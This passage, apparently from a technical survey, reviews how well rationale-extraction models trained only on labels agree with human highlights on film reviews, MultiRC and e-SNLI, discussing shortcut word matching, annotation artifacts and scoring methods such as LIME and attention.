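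In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) replaced A2R's small selector with BERT. During training, they also swapped some of the less informative words in each rationale for random ones before passing it to the predictor. Their models always keep 20% of the tokens.

The table combines the two sets of results. Shares marked "about" are estimates based on precision, recall and the A2R paper's figure for the share of tokens that people highlighted (18.7%).

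| Model | Text kept | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, later version | about 11% | 0.356 | 0.211 | 0.241 |
| HardKuma | about 17% | 0.311 | 0.283 | 0.270 |
| 3PLAYER | about 13% | 0.382 | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| A2R | about 12% | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.349 |
| A2R with BERT | 20% | 0.363 | 0.365 | 0.364 |
| A2R with BERT and noise | 20% | 0.385 | 0.387 | 0.386 |

A2R's token F1 is almost the same as the 0.351 for keeping the whole text, but the selections are very different. Nearly half the words A2R selects are highlighted, compared with about a fifth of all words in a review. Selecting a random 12% of the text would give an F1 of about 0.15. A2R is therefore much better than chance at finding the evidence, but it still misses two-thirds of it.

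The version with noise scores higher than the whole text while keeping only a fifth of it. It scores only slightly higher than the same model without noise, and Storek and colleagues report only weak statistical evidence for the difference (p < 0.1, over five training runs). Its predictions were 85.7% accurate, well below the 0.920 F1 of DeYoung and colleagues' extractor, which agreed less with human highlights. On film reviews, as on beer reviews, the model that predicts best does not necessarily agree most with them.

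The A2R paper also lists a token F1 of 0.139 for another implementation of the original model. That figure matches the score ERASER reports for a pipeline trained on human highlights, so it is not a fair baseline for models trained only on labels.

### A larger film-review dataset

After BeerAdvocate had its reviews withdrawn, Storek and colleagues built a replacement from two collections of film reviews. They trained on 40,000 IMDb reviews, validated on another 10,000, and tested on the 2,000 annotated reviews in ERASER. They searched the two collections for matching sentences of at least five words, after removing common words, and found none.

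On this dataset, the version with noise had an accuracy of 87.9% and a token F1 of 0.333, compared with 82.4% and 0.276 without noise. With the selector's BERT weights frozen, noise raised token F1 only from 0.300 to 0.305. A selector that can adapt its whole network therefore seems to need the noise more, since without noise it agreed less with the human highlights than the frozen one did.

A token F1 of 0.333 looks worse than the 0.386 on ERASER's own test reviews, despite 25 times as much training data. But the highlights differ. Because the model always keeps 20% of the text, its precision and recall are enough to estimate the share that people highlighted:

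| Test reviews | Estimated highlighted share | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Random 20% | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER test set | 20% | 0.385 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Combined dataset | 9% | 0.244 | 0.527 | 0.333 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The last two columns come from the formulas for random and full selections. The 9% share matches the original, incomplete highlights, which evidently cover most of the 2,000 reviews. Measured against these highlights, the model has higher recall and lower precision, as expected if it selects valid evidence that the annotators left unmarked. Its token F1 is about 2.6 times the random score on the combined dataset, compared with 1.9 times on the ERASER test set.

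The amount of highlighted text also varies between reviews. Annotators marked only very short phrases in a negative review of *Party Camp* but several sentences in one of *Absolute Power*, so a model that keeps a fixed share of every review can't match both. In 20 randomly chosen reviews, Storek and colleagues also found that training with noise tends to produce longer phrases, which are easier to read. In one case, though, the model left "film" out of a highlighted phrase that says the film "is cast perfectly". They suggest that the model learned from the noise to ignore words that appear in almost every review.

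### Scoring words after a full-text prediction

A different approach is to train an ordinary classifier on the whole text and then score how much each word mattered to the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME on their film-review classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of a review, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple model to the results. None of the three methods is an extractor, because the classifier still has access to every word.

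| Word scores | AUPRC | Drop in probability without the top words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The last column gives the average fall in the classifier's probability for its original prediction after removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. LIME's ranking agrees with people only slightly more than a random ranking does, but removing its top words affects the prediction most. Attention has the opposite pattern. The words that people highlight therefore partly differ from the words that most affect this classifier, even though it predicts almost perfectly.

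*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes MaRC, a newer method of this kind. For each review, MaRC searches for a mask that fades some words into blank padding, so that the classifier can predict the label from the remaining words but not from the faded ones. The search also favours short selections and similar mask values for neighbouring words. It takes two to three minutes per review.

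MaRC had a token F1 of 0.473 and an IOU F1 of 0.163 at the 0.5 threshold. The other methods compared, including LIME, scored 0.425 to 0.436 on token F1 and at most 0.125 on IOU F1. Without the term that favours similar values for neighbouring words, MaRC's token F1 fell only to 0.447, but its IOU F1 fell to 0.091. This is direct evidence that much of the gap between the two metrics depends on whether a method selects phrases or isolated words.

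MaRC's token F1 is hard to compare with the extractors' scores because the paper reports that the fuller highlights cover 31.4% of the words, while the other studies' figures point to about 20%. Keeping the entire text would score about 0.48 at 31.4% coverage, slightly more than MaRC, but 0.33 at 20%, far less than MaRC. The paper's own figure is the more natural reference for its scores, and at that coverage none of the methods it tests beats keeping the entire text. MaRC still ranks words clearly better than chance, with an average precision (a measure close to AUPRC) of 0.469, compared with about 0.31 for a random ranking.

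Brinner and Zarrieß' self-trained classifier also reads the whole review and uses a similar mask, but it avoids the slow search by producing the mask together with the prediction. During training, the model checks each mask by classifying the masked review itself. They report better agreement with the film-review highlights than for the scoring methods or the multi-part models they tested.

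## MultiRC: answering without the sentences people marked

Film reviews repeat their evidence, so an extractor can miss most of the highlights and still predict the verdict. MultiRC questions are meant to require several sentences at once. Even so, in four of five studies, extractors trained only on labels came within about five points of a model that read the full passage, with average overlap scores no higher than 0.25. The gap was small partly because the full-text models weren't very accurate either, and partly because a model can reject a wrong answer without finding any evidence against it.

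### Questions that need several sentences

Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*Looking Beyond the Surface*, 2018) built MultiRC from 871 short passages of news, fiction, school science and four other kinds of text. Crowd workers wrote questions about each passage, gave a correct answer and listed the sentences needed to find it. Other workers then saw each question with only one of its listed sentences and judged whether they could answer it. The researchers kept a question only if most workers said no for every listed sentence. On average, a question needs 2.4 of the about 14 sentences in a passage.

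One question is "What are we seeing when we see lightning?", and a correct answer is "The discharge of electrons". The two marked sentences are "Eventually the electrons are discharged" and "This is what we see as lightning". A reader needs both to confirm the answer, because only the first mentions electrons and only the second mentions lightning.

However, workers wrote most of the proposed answers after the one-sentence check. The check therefore shows that people could not answer the question from one marked sentence, but they might still have been able to judge a proposed answer from it. For example, a person who sees only "Eventually the electrons are discharged" might well accept the answer "The discharge of electrons".

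The highlights also belong to the question, not to each proposed answer, so they don't always include the best evidence against a wrong answer. For example, one question is who is stalking Mary, a woman in a horror plot. Khashabi and colleagues list five sentences that together identify the stalker as Timothy, a man she had hit. One wrong answer is "Her Boyfriend". The sentence reporting that the boyfriend is killed is strong evidence against that answer, but it is not one of the five. If those five are the highlights, an extractor would lose points for selecting that sentence, even though the choice is sensible.

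### Higher overlap, similar predictions

DeYoung and colleagues trained their version of the original extractor on MultiRC labels alone. It had a prediction F1 of 0.648 but scored zero on both token F1 and IOU F1. Training on highlights raised token F1 to 0.456 and IOU F1 to 0.271, but prediction F1 rose only to 0.655, the same as their classifier that read the whole passage.

DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zeros to a collapse in training, so the result does not measure how well label-only extractors can find evidence. Even a random quarter of the text would give a token F1 of about 0.21, so a score of 0.000 suggests that the selector kept almost nothing from the passage. If so, the model classified most answers using only the question and the answer.

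Other label-only extractors did not collapse in this way. Chen and colleagues trained a Sparse IB-type model, as did Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*. The table also includes the model from Glockner and colleagues that predicts from a single sentence.

| Study | Full text: prediction | Labels only: prediction | Labels only: overlap | With highlights: prediction | With highlights: overlap |
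|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.655 | 0.456 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | 0.668 | 0.621 | 0.249 | 0.664 | 0.540 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.707 | 0.654 | 0.158 | 0.687 | 0.361 |
| Glockner and colleagues | 0.677 | 0.668 | 0.214 | 0.691 | 0.461 |
| Yeo and colleagues | 0.760 | 0.641 | 0.231 | 0.676 | 0.527 |

The first two rows show F1 for prediction and token F1 for overlap. The other rows show accuracy for prediction and, for overlap, sentence F1, which counts whole sentences instead of tokens. The models trained with highlights had them for a quarter of the training examples in the second and last rows, and for every example in the others.

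People marked about 16% of the sentences in a passage, so keeping a random fifth of all sentences would give a sentence F1 of about 0.18, and keeping every sentence about 0.27. Chen and colleagues' model, which keeps a fifth, scored 0.158, no better than chance. Sparse IB's original token F1 of 0.249 is slightly better than chance but lower than the 0.291 for keeping the whole passage. Paranjape and colleagues tuned Sparse IB on the highlights, which may explain part of the gap between the two models' scores.

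Paranjape and colleagues also tested a version of Sparse IB that selects words instead of sentences. It predicted better, with an F1 of 0.656, but its IOU F1 of 0.270 was still below the 0.292 for the whole passage.

In all five studies, training on human highlights raised the rationales' overlap with those highlights by 0.20 to 0.46, but raised the prediction score by only 0.01 to 0.04. Finding the marked sentences would therefore do little to improve the predictions of a model trained only on labels.

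Methods that score words after a full-text prediction have a similar problem. In tests by DeYoung and colleagues, attention had an AUPRC of 0.244, gradients 0.224 and LIME 0.208, compared with 0.186 for random scores. But removing LIME's top-ranked words lowered the classifier's probability for its original answer by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.036 for attention. The words with the largest effect on this classifier were mostly outside the marked sentences.

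### A low bar for accuracy

A model that always answers "false" is right on 57.2% of the test examples used by Glockner and colleagues. Their full-text BERT model was right on 67.7%, and their single-sentence extractor on 66.8%. BERT therefore made only about a quarter fewer errors than the model that always answers "false". Nearly matching BERT's accuracy here is weak evidence that an extractor has found what a reader would need.

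Chen and colleagues report a lower accuracy, 54.8%, for always choosing the more common label. Their extractor beat that baseline by 10.6 points and their full-text model beat it by 15.9. Yeo and colleagues used a stronger full-text model based on RoBERTa, which reached 76%. Their version of Sparse IB, built on the same language model, reached only 64.1%, so hiding most of the passage reduced accuracy much more than the older results suggest.

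The prediction F1 scores can make the models look better than they are. DeYoung and colleagues average the F1 for "true" answers and the F1 for "false" ones. Always giving the same answer scores zero on one of the two, so its average is only 0.363, and a model's score of 0.648 seems far better. In accuracy, the same kind of model beats always giving the same answer by only about ten points.

On MultiRC, people do much better than a simple classifier based on shared words. Khashabi and colleagues measured F1 for picking out the correct answers, and human solvers scored 0.818 while the classifier scored 0.635. These scores are not comparable with those in the table. The extractors are built on small language models from 2018 and 2019, so their accuracies don't show how well current models would do on MultiRC.

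### Judging each sentence separately

The single-sentence extractor did badly on film reviews, but it is useful here because it shows which sentence produced each answer. Glockner and colleagues pair the question and proposed answer with each sentence of the passage. They add a candidate that contains only the question and answer, in case the model can decide without the passage. As on the film reviews, BERT scores each candidate for both labels, and the highest-scoring candidate supplies the rationale and the final answer.

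The weights that training puts on the candidates' losses must add up to 1. Otherwise, the model could lower the total loss indefinitely by giving every candidate a large negative score, without learning the task. An adjustable temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour the highest-scoring candidates.

A model that selects one sentence can't match highlights that always include at least two. In the published single-sentence results, recall was about 45% of precision, so a model that always chose a marked sentence would have a sentence F1 of about 0.62.

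The actual score was 0.214, with a standard deviation of 0.151 over three training runs that differed only in their random seed:

| Run | Accuracy | Chosen sentences that people marked | Right answer from a marked sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 53.1% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 50.7% | 32.8% |

Two of the three runs had a sentence F1 of about 0.32 and the other had zero, so the average doesn't describe any of them. In the two successful runs, token F1 was about 0.31, slightly higher than the score for keeping the whole passage, although the model kept only one of about 15 sentences.

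A sentence chosen at random would be marked about 16% of the time, so random choice can't explain the failed run's precision of 0.0%. The model probably kept choosing the candidate with no sentence. If so, its accuracy of 61.3% reflects what BERT can learn from the questions and answers alone, about four points more than always answering "false". The zero overlap in ERASER may have a similar cause.

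Even in the best run, only a little over half of the correct answers came from a marked sentence. Glockner and colleagues also tested a version that could select two sentences. When trained on labels alone, it still chose a single sentence 99.0% of the time and had a sentence F1 of 0.275. They think this may be partly due to how they combined sentences. Their method takes the larger value at each position of the two sentences' numerical representations, which may lose the connection between the sentences.

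Training on highlights led the two-sentence model to use both sentences in 51.4% of cases, but its accuracy stayed at 67.7%. It answered correctly from a complete set of marked sentences in only 7.1% of examples.

### Rejecting an answer without evidence

The choice of sentence depends strongly on whether the answer is true. Glockner and colleagues took the best single-sentence model of each kind and checked how often its chosen sentence was a marked one in the validation data:

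| Proposed answer | Model's judgement | Trained on labels only | Trained on highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| True | False | 62.3% | 78.2% |
| False | True | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| False | False | 36.2% | 80.3% |

The label-only model usually chose a marked sentence when it correctly accepted an answer. When it correctly rejected one, it usually chose an unmarked sentence, but it still chose marked sentences more than twice as often as chance would predict.

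The training method explains much of this difference. Suppose a sentence supporting the proposed answer scores 3 for "true", and every other sentence scores about 1 for "false". If the answer is true, the supporting sentence has by far the highest score and becomes the rationale. If the answer is false, no sentence supports it, so they all score about 1 for "false" and tiny differences determine which becomes the rationale. The prediction is right whichever sentence is selected, so training on the labels doesn't push the model to select the marked one.

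For example, one question is what Mary was doing when Max saw a squirrel, and the proposed answer is "reading". The label-only model correctly answered "false" after selecting a sentence about Max and Mary going on adventures together. Like many others, that sentence doesn't mention reading. The model trained on highlights gave the same answer but selected the sentence in which Max chases the squirrel, which a person would be more likely to consult.

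A human reader can also reject an answer because nothing in the passage supports it. This is often the only way to reject one in MultiRC, where a question can have several correct answers, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. But a short rationale can't show that the rest of the passage lacks support. When an extractor rejects an answer, the sentence it selects may therefore explain very little, even if the rejection is correct.

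To see whether this behaviour came from their training method, Glockner and colleagues tested the ordinary full-text BERT model on passages with all the marked sentences removed. BERT still rejected 81.8% of the false answers but accepted only 28.4% of the true ones.

Without the marked sentences, BERT rejected 81.8% of the false answers, but it also rejected 71.6% of the true ones. It was mostly answering "false" by default, so the 81.8% does not show that it could recognise false answers. If the validation data have the same share of false answers as the test data, its overall accuracy was about 59%, barely better than always answering "false". The marked sentences therefore matter for accuracy mainly because they allow the model to accept true answers.

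Training on highlights mostly improved which sentences the model chose for rejected answers, where precision rose by 44.1 points. It also made the model more likely to reject answers. When only one of the two models was right about a true answer, it was the model trained only on labels 82.7% of the time. For false answers, it was the model trained on highlights 81.5% of the time. This difference in errors helps explain why a large gain in overlap produced only a small gain in accuracy.

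Closer overlap with human highlights can even mean that the model selects text it doesn't need. Glockner and colleagues looked at cases where the label-only model and the two-sentence model trained on highlights gave the same answer, and the two-sentence model chose the label-only model's sentence plus another. They then tested each sentence alone. When the answer was "true", the shared sentence was enough to produce it 96.8% of the time, and the added sentence 51.3%. When it was "false", the added sentence was enough 99.5% of the time and the shared one 79.4%. So for "true" answers, the model often selected the added sentence to match the highlights, and that sentence had little effect on the prediction.

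The researchers recommend that future datasets include questions the passage doesn't answer. A model would then have to distinguish an answer the passage contradicts from one it merely fails to support, and could no longer correctly label an answer "false" just because no sentence supports it.

### Matching words instead of combining sentences

When the single-sentence models accepted an answer, the sentence they chose usually shared many words with that answer. Overlap with the question mattered less. This shortcut works for the lightning question, where "electrons" appears in both the answer and a marked sentence, but it fails for a question about where a girl called Jenny and her friends fell asleep. In the story, they walk to the sand and lie down on towels, but the proposed answer is "in the water". The label-only model selected a sentence in which they put on bathing suits and go to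 the water, and wrongly accepted the answer.

The model trained on highlights selected the sentence in which the friends fall asleep and correctly answered "false". That sentence doesn't mention where they are, so this doesn't prove that the model understood the story either. It may have learned to reject an answer when a sentence shares words with the question but not with the answer. Almost all the sentences it used for rejections fit that pattern.

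To find out how far word matching alone could go, Glockner and colleagues built a classifier that uses only two numbers. It gives each sentence a score:

score = 0.4 × words shared with the question + 1.0 × words shared with the answer

The classifier selects the sentence with the highest score and predicts "true" or "false" from that sentence's two word counts. In the lightning example, counting only content words, "Eventually the electrons are discharged" scores 1.0 because it shares "electrons" with the answer. "This is what we see as lightning" scores at most 0.8, for "see" and "lightning". The classifier would select the first sentence and might accept the answer without using the second. But an invented wrong answer, "an increase in differences", would score 2.0 on the sentence "Over time the differences increase", so the classifier would be even more likely to accept it.

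This classifier had a prediction F1 of 0.581 on the test data, compared with 0.673 for full-text BERT and 0.363 for always answering "false". Word matching thus accounts for a large part, but not all, of BERT's lead over always answering "false".

Glockner and colleagues then grouped the test examples by how many of three single-sentence models judged them correctly. They replaced the failed run with a new one for this analysis.

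| Single-sentence models that were right | Examples | F1 of word-matching classifier | F1 of full-text BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 0.697 | 0.933 |
| Two | 1,114 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| One | 779 | 0.375 | 0.439 |
| None | 641 | 0.288 | 0.118 |

All three models were right on 48% of the examples, although each could use only one sentence. That sentence may not contain enough evidence in all of these examples. Three unrelated models that were each right 69% of the time would all be right on about 33% of examples, and because there are only two possible answers, a model that answers "false" by default gets many examples right without any evidence.

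The last row is stronger evidence of a shared shortcut. If these models' errors were unrelated, they would all be wrong on only about 3% of the examples, but they were all wrong on 13%. Full-text BERT, which could have combined sentences, did far worse than chance on those examples. It therefore seems to have relied on much the same cues as the single-sentence models, though some wrong labels in the data may have added to the effect.

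### How much the marked sentences help

*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) argues that highlights in tasks like MultiRC mark information needed for a correct prediction, so finding them is a step in the task itself rather than a sign of plausibility. Results from Paranjape and colleagues support the claim that the highlights mark needed information. A model they trained and tested on the marked sentences alone had a prediction F1 of 0.766, compared with 0.668 for the whole passage. The rest of the passage makes the task harder for a model of this size.

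Sparse IB keeps more sentences on average than people marked, but scored only 0.621. Its predictor always receives the full question and answer, so it has some information about the label even when the selection is poor. Early in training, if the predictor judges answers by matching words, training also does little to push the selector to add the second sentence that a reader would need. Training on labels alone may therefore leave the model matching words, even though using both sentences would make its predictions more accurate.

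A small number of highlights can help a great deal. Yeo and colleagues used highlights for 10% of the training examples, about 2,400, to train a separate model that classifies a sentence as supporting the proposed answer, contradicting it or doing neither. They treated highlighted sentences as supporting true answers and contradicting false ones. They then used this model to label the sentences in the training passages, and trained the selector to keep those labelled relevant.

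The resulting extractor had an accuracy of 72.5% and a sentence F1 of 0.564, compared with 64.1% and 0.231 for their label-only version of Sparse IB. Training on all the highlights gave 74.3% and 0.641. Yeo and colleagues describe their gain as more than 100% over unsupervised approaches, but their selector learned indirectly from highlights, and also from a large language model already trained to recognise support and contradiction. Their assumption about false answers is also doubtful for MultiRC, since a marked sentence may have nothing to do with a particular wrong answer. Even so, the selector learned which sentences bear on a question, including when the answer is false, which it had not learned from the labels alone.

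## e-SNLI: short texts and highlights that depend on the label

In e-SNLI, the label determines which of the two sentences annotators could mark, whereas the highlighted sentences in MultiRC are the same whether a proposed answer is true or false. DeYoung and colleagues' extractor, trained on labels alone, had a prediction F1 of 0.903 on e-SNLI but a token F1 of 0.379, about what it would have scored by keeping every word.

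### A different marking rule for each label

The task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The three pairs below come from *e-SNLI*. The last column is a guess at what a person would mark, based on the written explanations.

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis | Marking rule | Words a person might mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck. | A man is touching a truck. | At least one premise word, hypothesis words optional | "leans over", "touching" |
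| Contradiction | An adult dressed in black holds a stick. | An adult is walking away, empty-handed. | At least one word in each sentence | "holds", "stick", "empty-handed" |
| Neutral | A child laughs in a swing while a woman stands behind her (shortened). | A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing. | Hypothesis words only | "mother", "daughter" |

In the neutral pair, the annotator explained that a child need not be a daughter and a woman need not be a mother. That explanation depends on "child" and "woman", which the rule didn't allow annotators to highlight. An extractor that selected "child", "woman", "mother" and "daughter" would give its predictor all the words being compared, but its precision would be 0.5 and its token F1 0.67.

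Training on labels doesn't encourage an extractor to follow this rule. The loss rewards accurate predictions and short selections, and without "child" and "woman" the predictor can't determine whether the premise mentions a mother and daughter. The selector also doesn't receive the label, so it would have to predict which pairs are neutral to leave out the premise only in those pairs. The missing premise would then reveal the label to the predictor, regardless of which words remained.

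Annotators also didn't have to mark all the evidence. For neutral and contradictory pairs, one valid element was enough. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, therefore call the highlights incomplete, while DeYoung's team treats them as more or less complete. In one pair from *REFER*, the premise describes a man pushing a cart and the hypothesis describes a woman smoking a cigarette. One person could mark "man" and "woman", and another "pushing" and "smoking". Both would have a good reason for the label, but their token F1 would be zero.

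### About the same score as keeping everything

The next table gives DeYoung and colleagues' results. BERT-to-BERT, the two-stage model mentioned earlier, learns to pick out highlighted words and then trains a separate predictor.

| Model | Prediction F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text classifier | 0.960 | none | none |
| Extractor, labels only | 0.903 | 0.379 | 0.261 |
| Extractor, with highlights | 0.917 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
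| BERT-to-BERT, with highlights | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

By the earlier formula, keeping all the text would give a token F1 of about 0.41, since 25.6% of it is highlighted. That estimate could be off by about 0.03, so the extractor's 0.379 may not be worse than keeping everything. The researchers don't report how much text the extractor kept. If it kept a quarter, it did much better than the 0.26 expected from random words, but if it kept about 73%, random words would have scored just as well.

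Training on highlights raised token F1 by 0.313 but prediction F1 by only 0.014. Some of the gain in token F1 may come from learning the marking rules rather than from selecting better evidence.

The last two rows have nearly the same overlap, but their prediction scores differ by 0.184. Joint training may partly explain the gap, since it lets the selector keep any words that help its own predictor, including words that people left unmarked. DeYoung's team suggests that BERT-to-BERT may predict worse in general because it can select only whole sentences, but that can't explain the gap here, because on e-SNLI it selected individual words.

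### How one extra word changes the span score

Highlights in e-SNLI average only 1.6 tokens, so a single extra word can decide whether a selection counts as a match:

| Highlight | Span IOU, exact selection | With one extra word | With two extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 words | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 13 words, as in film reviews | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

If a person marked "stick" and the model selected "a stick", the IOU is exactly 0.5, which counts as a match only under the looser "at least 0.5" rule.

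The choice of rule affects random selections too. A selector that keeps each word with a probability of one third has about a 15% chance of selecting a given mid-sentence word without either neighbour, and about a 10% chance of selecting it as part of a two-word span. It would therefore match about 15% of one-word highlights under the stricter rule and 25% under the looser one. The benchmark doesn't include a random baseline for IOU F1, so the extractor's score of 0.261 is hard to judge.

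Short highlights also explain why the extractor's two overlap scores are closer together here than on film reviews. A single selected word can match an e-SNLI highlight exactly.

### Why LIME agrees best with people here

On film reviews, attention weights ranked words most like people did, and LIME barely beat random scores. On e-SNLI the order is reversed:

| Word scores | AUPRC | Drop in probability without the top words |
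|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Random | 0.357 | 0.081 |

The most likely reason is that LIME scores a word by how much the prediction changes without it, which is close to what annotators did when they marked the words they considered essential to the label. In a pair of short sentences, few other words provide the same evidence as "empty-handed". A film review has many words that indicate the verdict, so removing one barely changes the prediction, even if a person would highlight that word. Removing LIME's top words lowered the classifier's probability for its original answer by 0.437 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.187 on film reviews.

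Length probably matters as well. A 16-token text has 65,536 possible combinations of kept and deleted words, while a 774-token review has about 10²³³. The same number of altered copies therefore gives LIME much noisier estimates for a review.

In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) scored the two sentences separately, using a smaller classifier that was about 81% accurate. They compared LIME with attention weights above a threshold and with Anchors, which looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change. The first row below is calculated from their keep-everything precision.

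| Method | Premise token F1 | Hypothesis token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.196 | 0.399 |
| Attention, with extra training terms | 0.222 | 0.578 |
| Anchors | 0.271 | 0.580 |
| LIME | 0.537 | 0.616 |
| Model trained on highlights | 0.557 | 0.654 |

LIME came close to the model trained on highlights. Among the methods that did not use highlights in training, only LIME beat keeping the whole premise. It took 64 seconds per pair, compared with 0.01 seconds for attention.

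One of the extra training terms builds the annotators' rule into the model. It pushes the highest attention weight in the premise towards 1 for entailment and contradiction, and towards 0 for neutral pairs. Training therefore uses information about how people marked the data, though no individual highlights. Although this term acts on the premise, the extra terms helped mainly with the hypothesis. The researchers chose their settings partly by hypothesis F1 on the development data, which may have favoured that sentence.

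### Guessing the label without the premise

The pairs in e-SNLI come from an older dataset, SNLI. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Their writing habits left clues to the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of the test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 72% for a BERT model that is also given only the hypothesis.

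Contradictory hypotheses often contain "nobody", "no" or "never", or the word "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses add details that the caption doesn't mention, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". They also tend to be longer. Their median length is nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists negation words as the strongest clues to contradiction.

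An extractor that is penalized for each word it keeps can keep fewer words by relying on these clues. The effect on its overlap score depends on the label. Gururangan and colleagues give three hypotheses for a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks. The contradictory one is that she "is not taking money" for them. An extractor might keep only "not", while a person would also have to mark something in the premise, probably "selling", so the shortcut lowers overlap on this pair. The neutral hypothesis adds that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family. Here the shortcut doesn't lower overlap, because the clue is the added purpose, which a person would also mark, and the rule for neutral pairs excludes the premise.

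An extractor can get a respectable overall score even if it ignores the premise. Thorne's team found that people marked 35.2% of hypothesis tokens but only 18.5% of premise tokens. If these shares average to 25.6% over the whole text, hypotheses make up about 43% of the tokens, and selecting only the entire hypothesis would give a token F1 of about 0.44. This estimate is rough because the 25.6% comes from a different way of combining annotations than the other two percentages. But it is higher than the 0.379 scored by an extractor that predicts labels far better than any model that sees only the hypothesis.

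The words people highlight often differ from the words that reveal the label. Thorne and colleagues noticed that their model trained on highlights tended to select common words such as "man", "woman" and "dog". Most of its frequent choices were not on published lists of label clues.

The clues are also much less useful for explaining a label than for guessing it. In an experiment in *e-SNLI*, one model predicted labels and another wrote explanations, both from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, the first model got 66 labels right, but the second model's explanations scored only about 7 out of 100, even with partial credit.

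Models that read both sentences benefit from the clues too. Gururangan's team divided the SNLI test pairs by whether their hypothesis-only classifier was right. The best of three models that read both sentences was 93.4% accurate on the pairs that classifier got right and 72.7% accurate on the rest. These models therefore did more than match clue words, but their overall accuracy overstates how well they compared the sentences.

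### Later extractors trained only on labels

Few later extractors trained without highlights have published e-SNLI scores. *Rationalizing Text Matching* (Swanson, Yu and Lei, 2020) describes a model for pairs of texts. It assigns a penalty to matching each premise word with each hypothesis word, then uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing up two sets of items, to find the set of matches with the lowest total penalty. In one version, the experimenter fixes the number of matched pairs, and only the matched words' representations reach the predictor. Because a recurrent network has already processed each sentence, those representations can carry some information about dropped words, so the model is not strictly an extractor.

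| Matched pairs | Text kept | Accuracy | Token F1 | Random selection of that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.6% | 81.3% | 0.278 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 29.6% | 81.3% | 0.398 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 38.7% | 81.4% | 0.354 | 0.31 |

All three versions beat the estimated random score, but the best only roughly matches the score from keeping every word. With three pairs, token F1 was 0.500 on hypotheses and 0.286 on premises. The neutral rule must account for some of this difference, because the model always selects a premise word for each hypothesis word. In a neutral pair, every premise word it selects counts as an error, so its precision can't exceed 0.5. Swanson and colleagues point out that the highlights sometimes cover only one sentence.

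In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) tested A2R and a variant of FRESH, both of which hide the unselected words from the predictor. The FRESH variant keeps the words that matter most to a full-text classifier, rather than training a selector. It measures how much each word matters with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients over a series of steps between a blank input and the real one. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini list these results next to those of their own model, which also learns from the full text.

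| Model, no highlights in training | Prediction F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2R | 0.527 | 0.295 | 0.485 |
| FRESH variant | 0.729 | 0.537 | 0.388 |
| REFER | 0.907 | 0.444 | 0.596 |

FRESH has the highest token F1, 0.537, but its AUPRC is only slightly above the 0.357 that DeYoung's team found for random scores. FRESH's two scores are hard to reconcile if they describe the same ranking, so the 0.537 may come from a different way of calculating token F1. FRESH's prediction F1 is about the same as the 72% accuracy of BERT without the premise, and A2R's is well below that, so neither result is good evidence that the predictor compared the two sentences.

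REFER's training adds two terms to the loss, one rewarding selections that are enough for the right prediction and the other rewarding those whose removal makes that prediction harder. Trained without these terms or human highlights, the model had a token F1 of 0.254 and an AUPRC of 0.211, worse than random. Adding the two terms raised the scores to 0.444 and 0.596. On this dataset, rewarding the selector for finding words that matter to the prediction brought its choices closer to people's, as LIME's results would suggest. But the researchers considered overlap with human highlights when choosing their settings, so some of the agreement may come from tuning.

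### Edits by larger language models

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked language models to make the smallest edit that would change their own prediction. On e-SNLI, the share of edits that fell on human highlights rose from 0.257 for the smallest LLaMA model to 0.505 for the largest, and from 0.341 to 0.498 for Qwen models. These scores aren't comparable with token F1 because they measure only precision and the models only decided whether the premise entailed the hypothesis. The largest models' edits changed their own answers about nine times out of ten, even though about half the edits fell outside the human highlights.

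## Why an accurate extractor need not choose the human evidence

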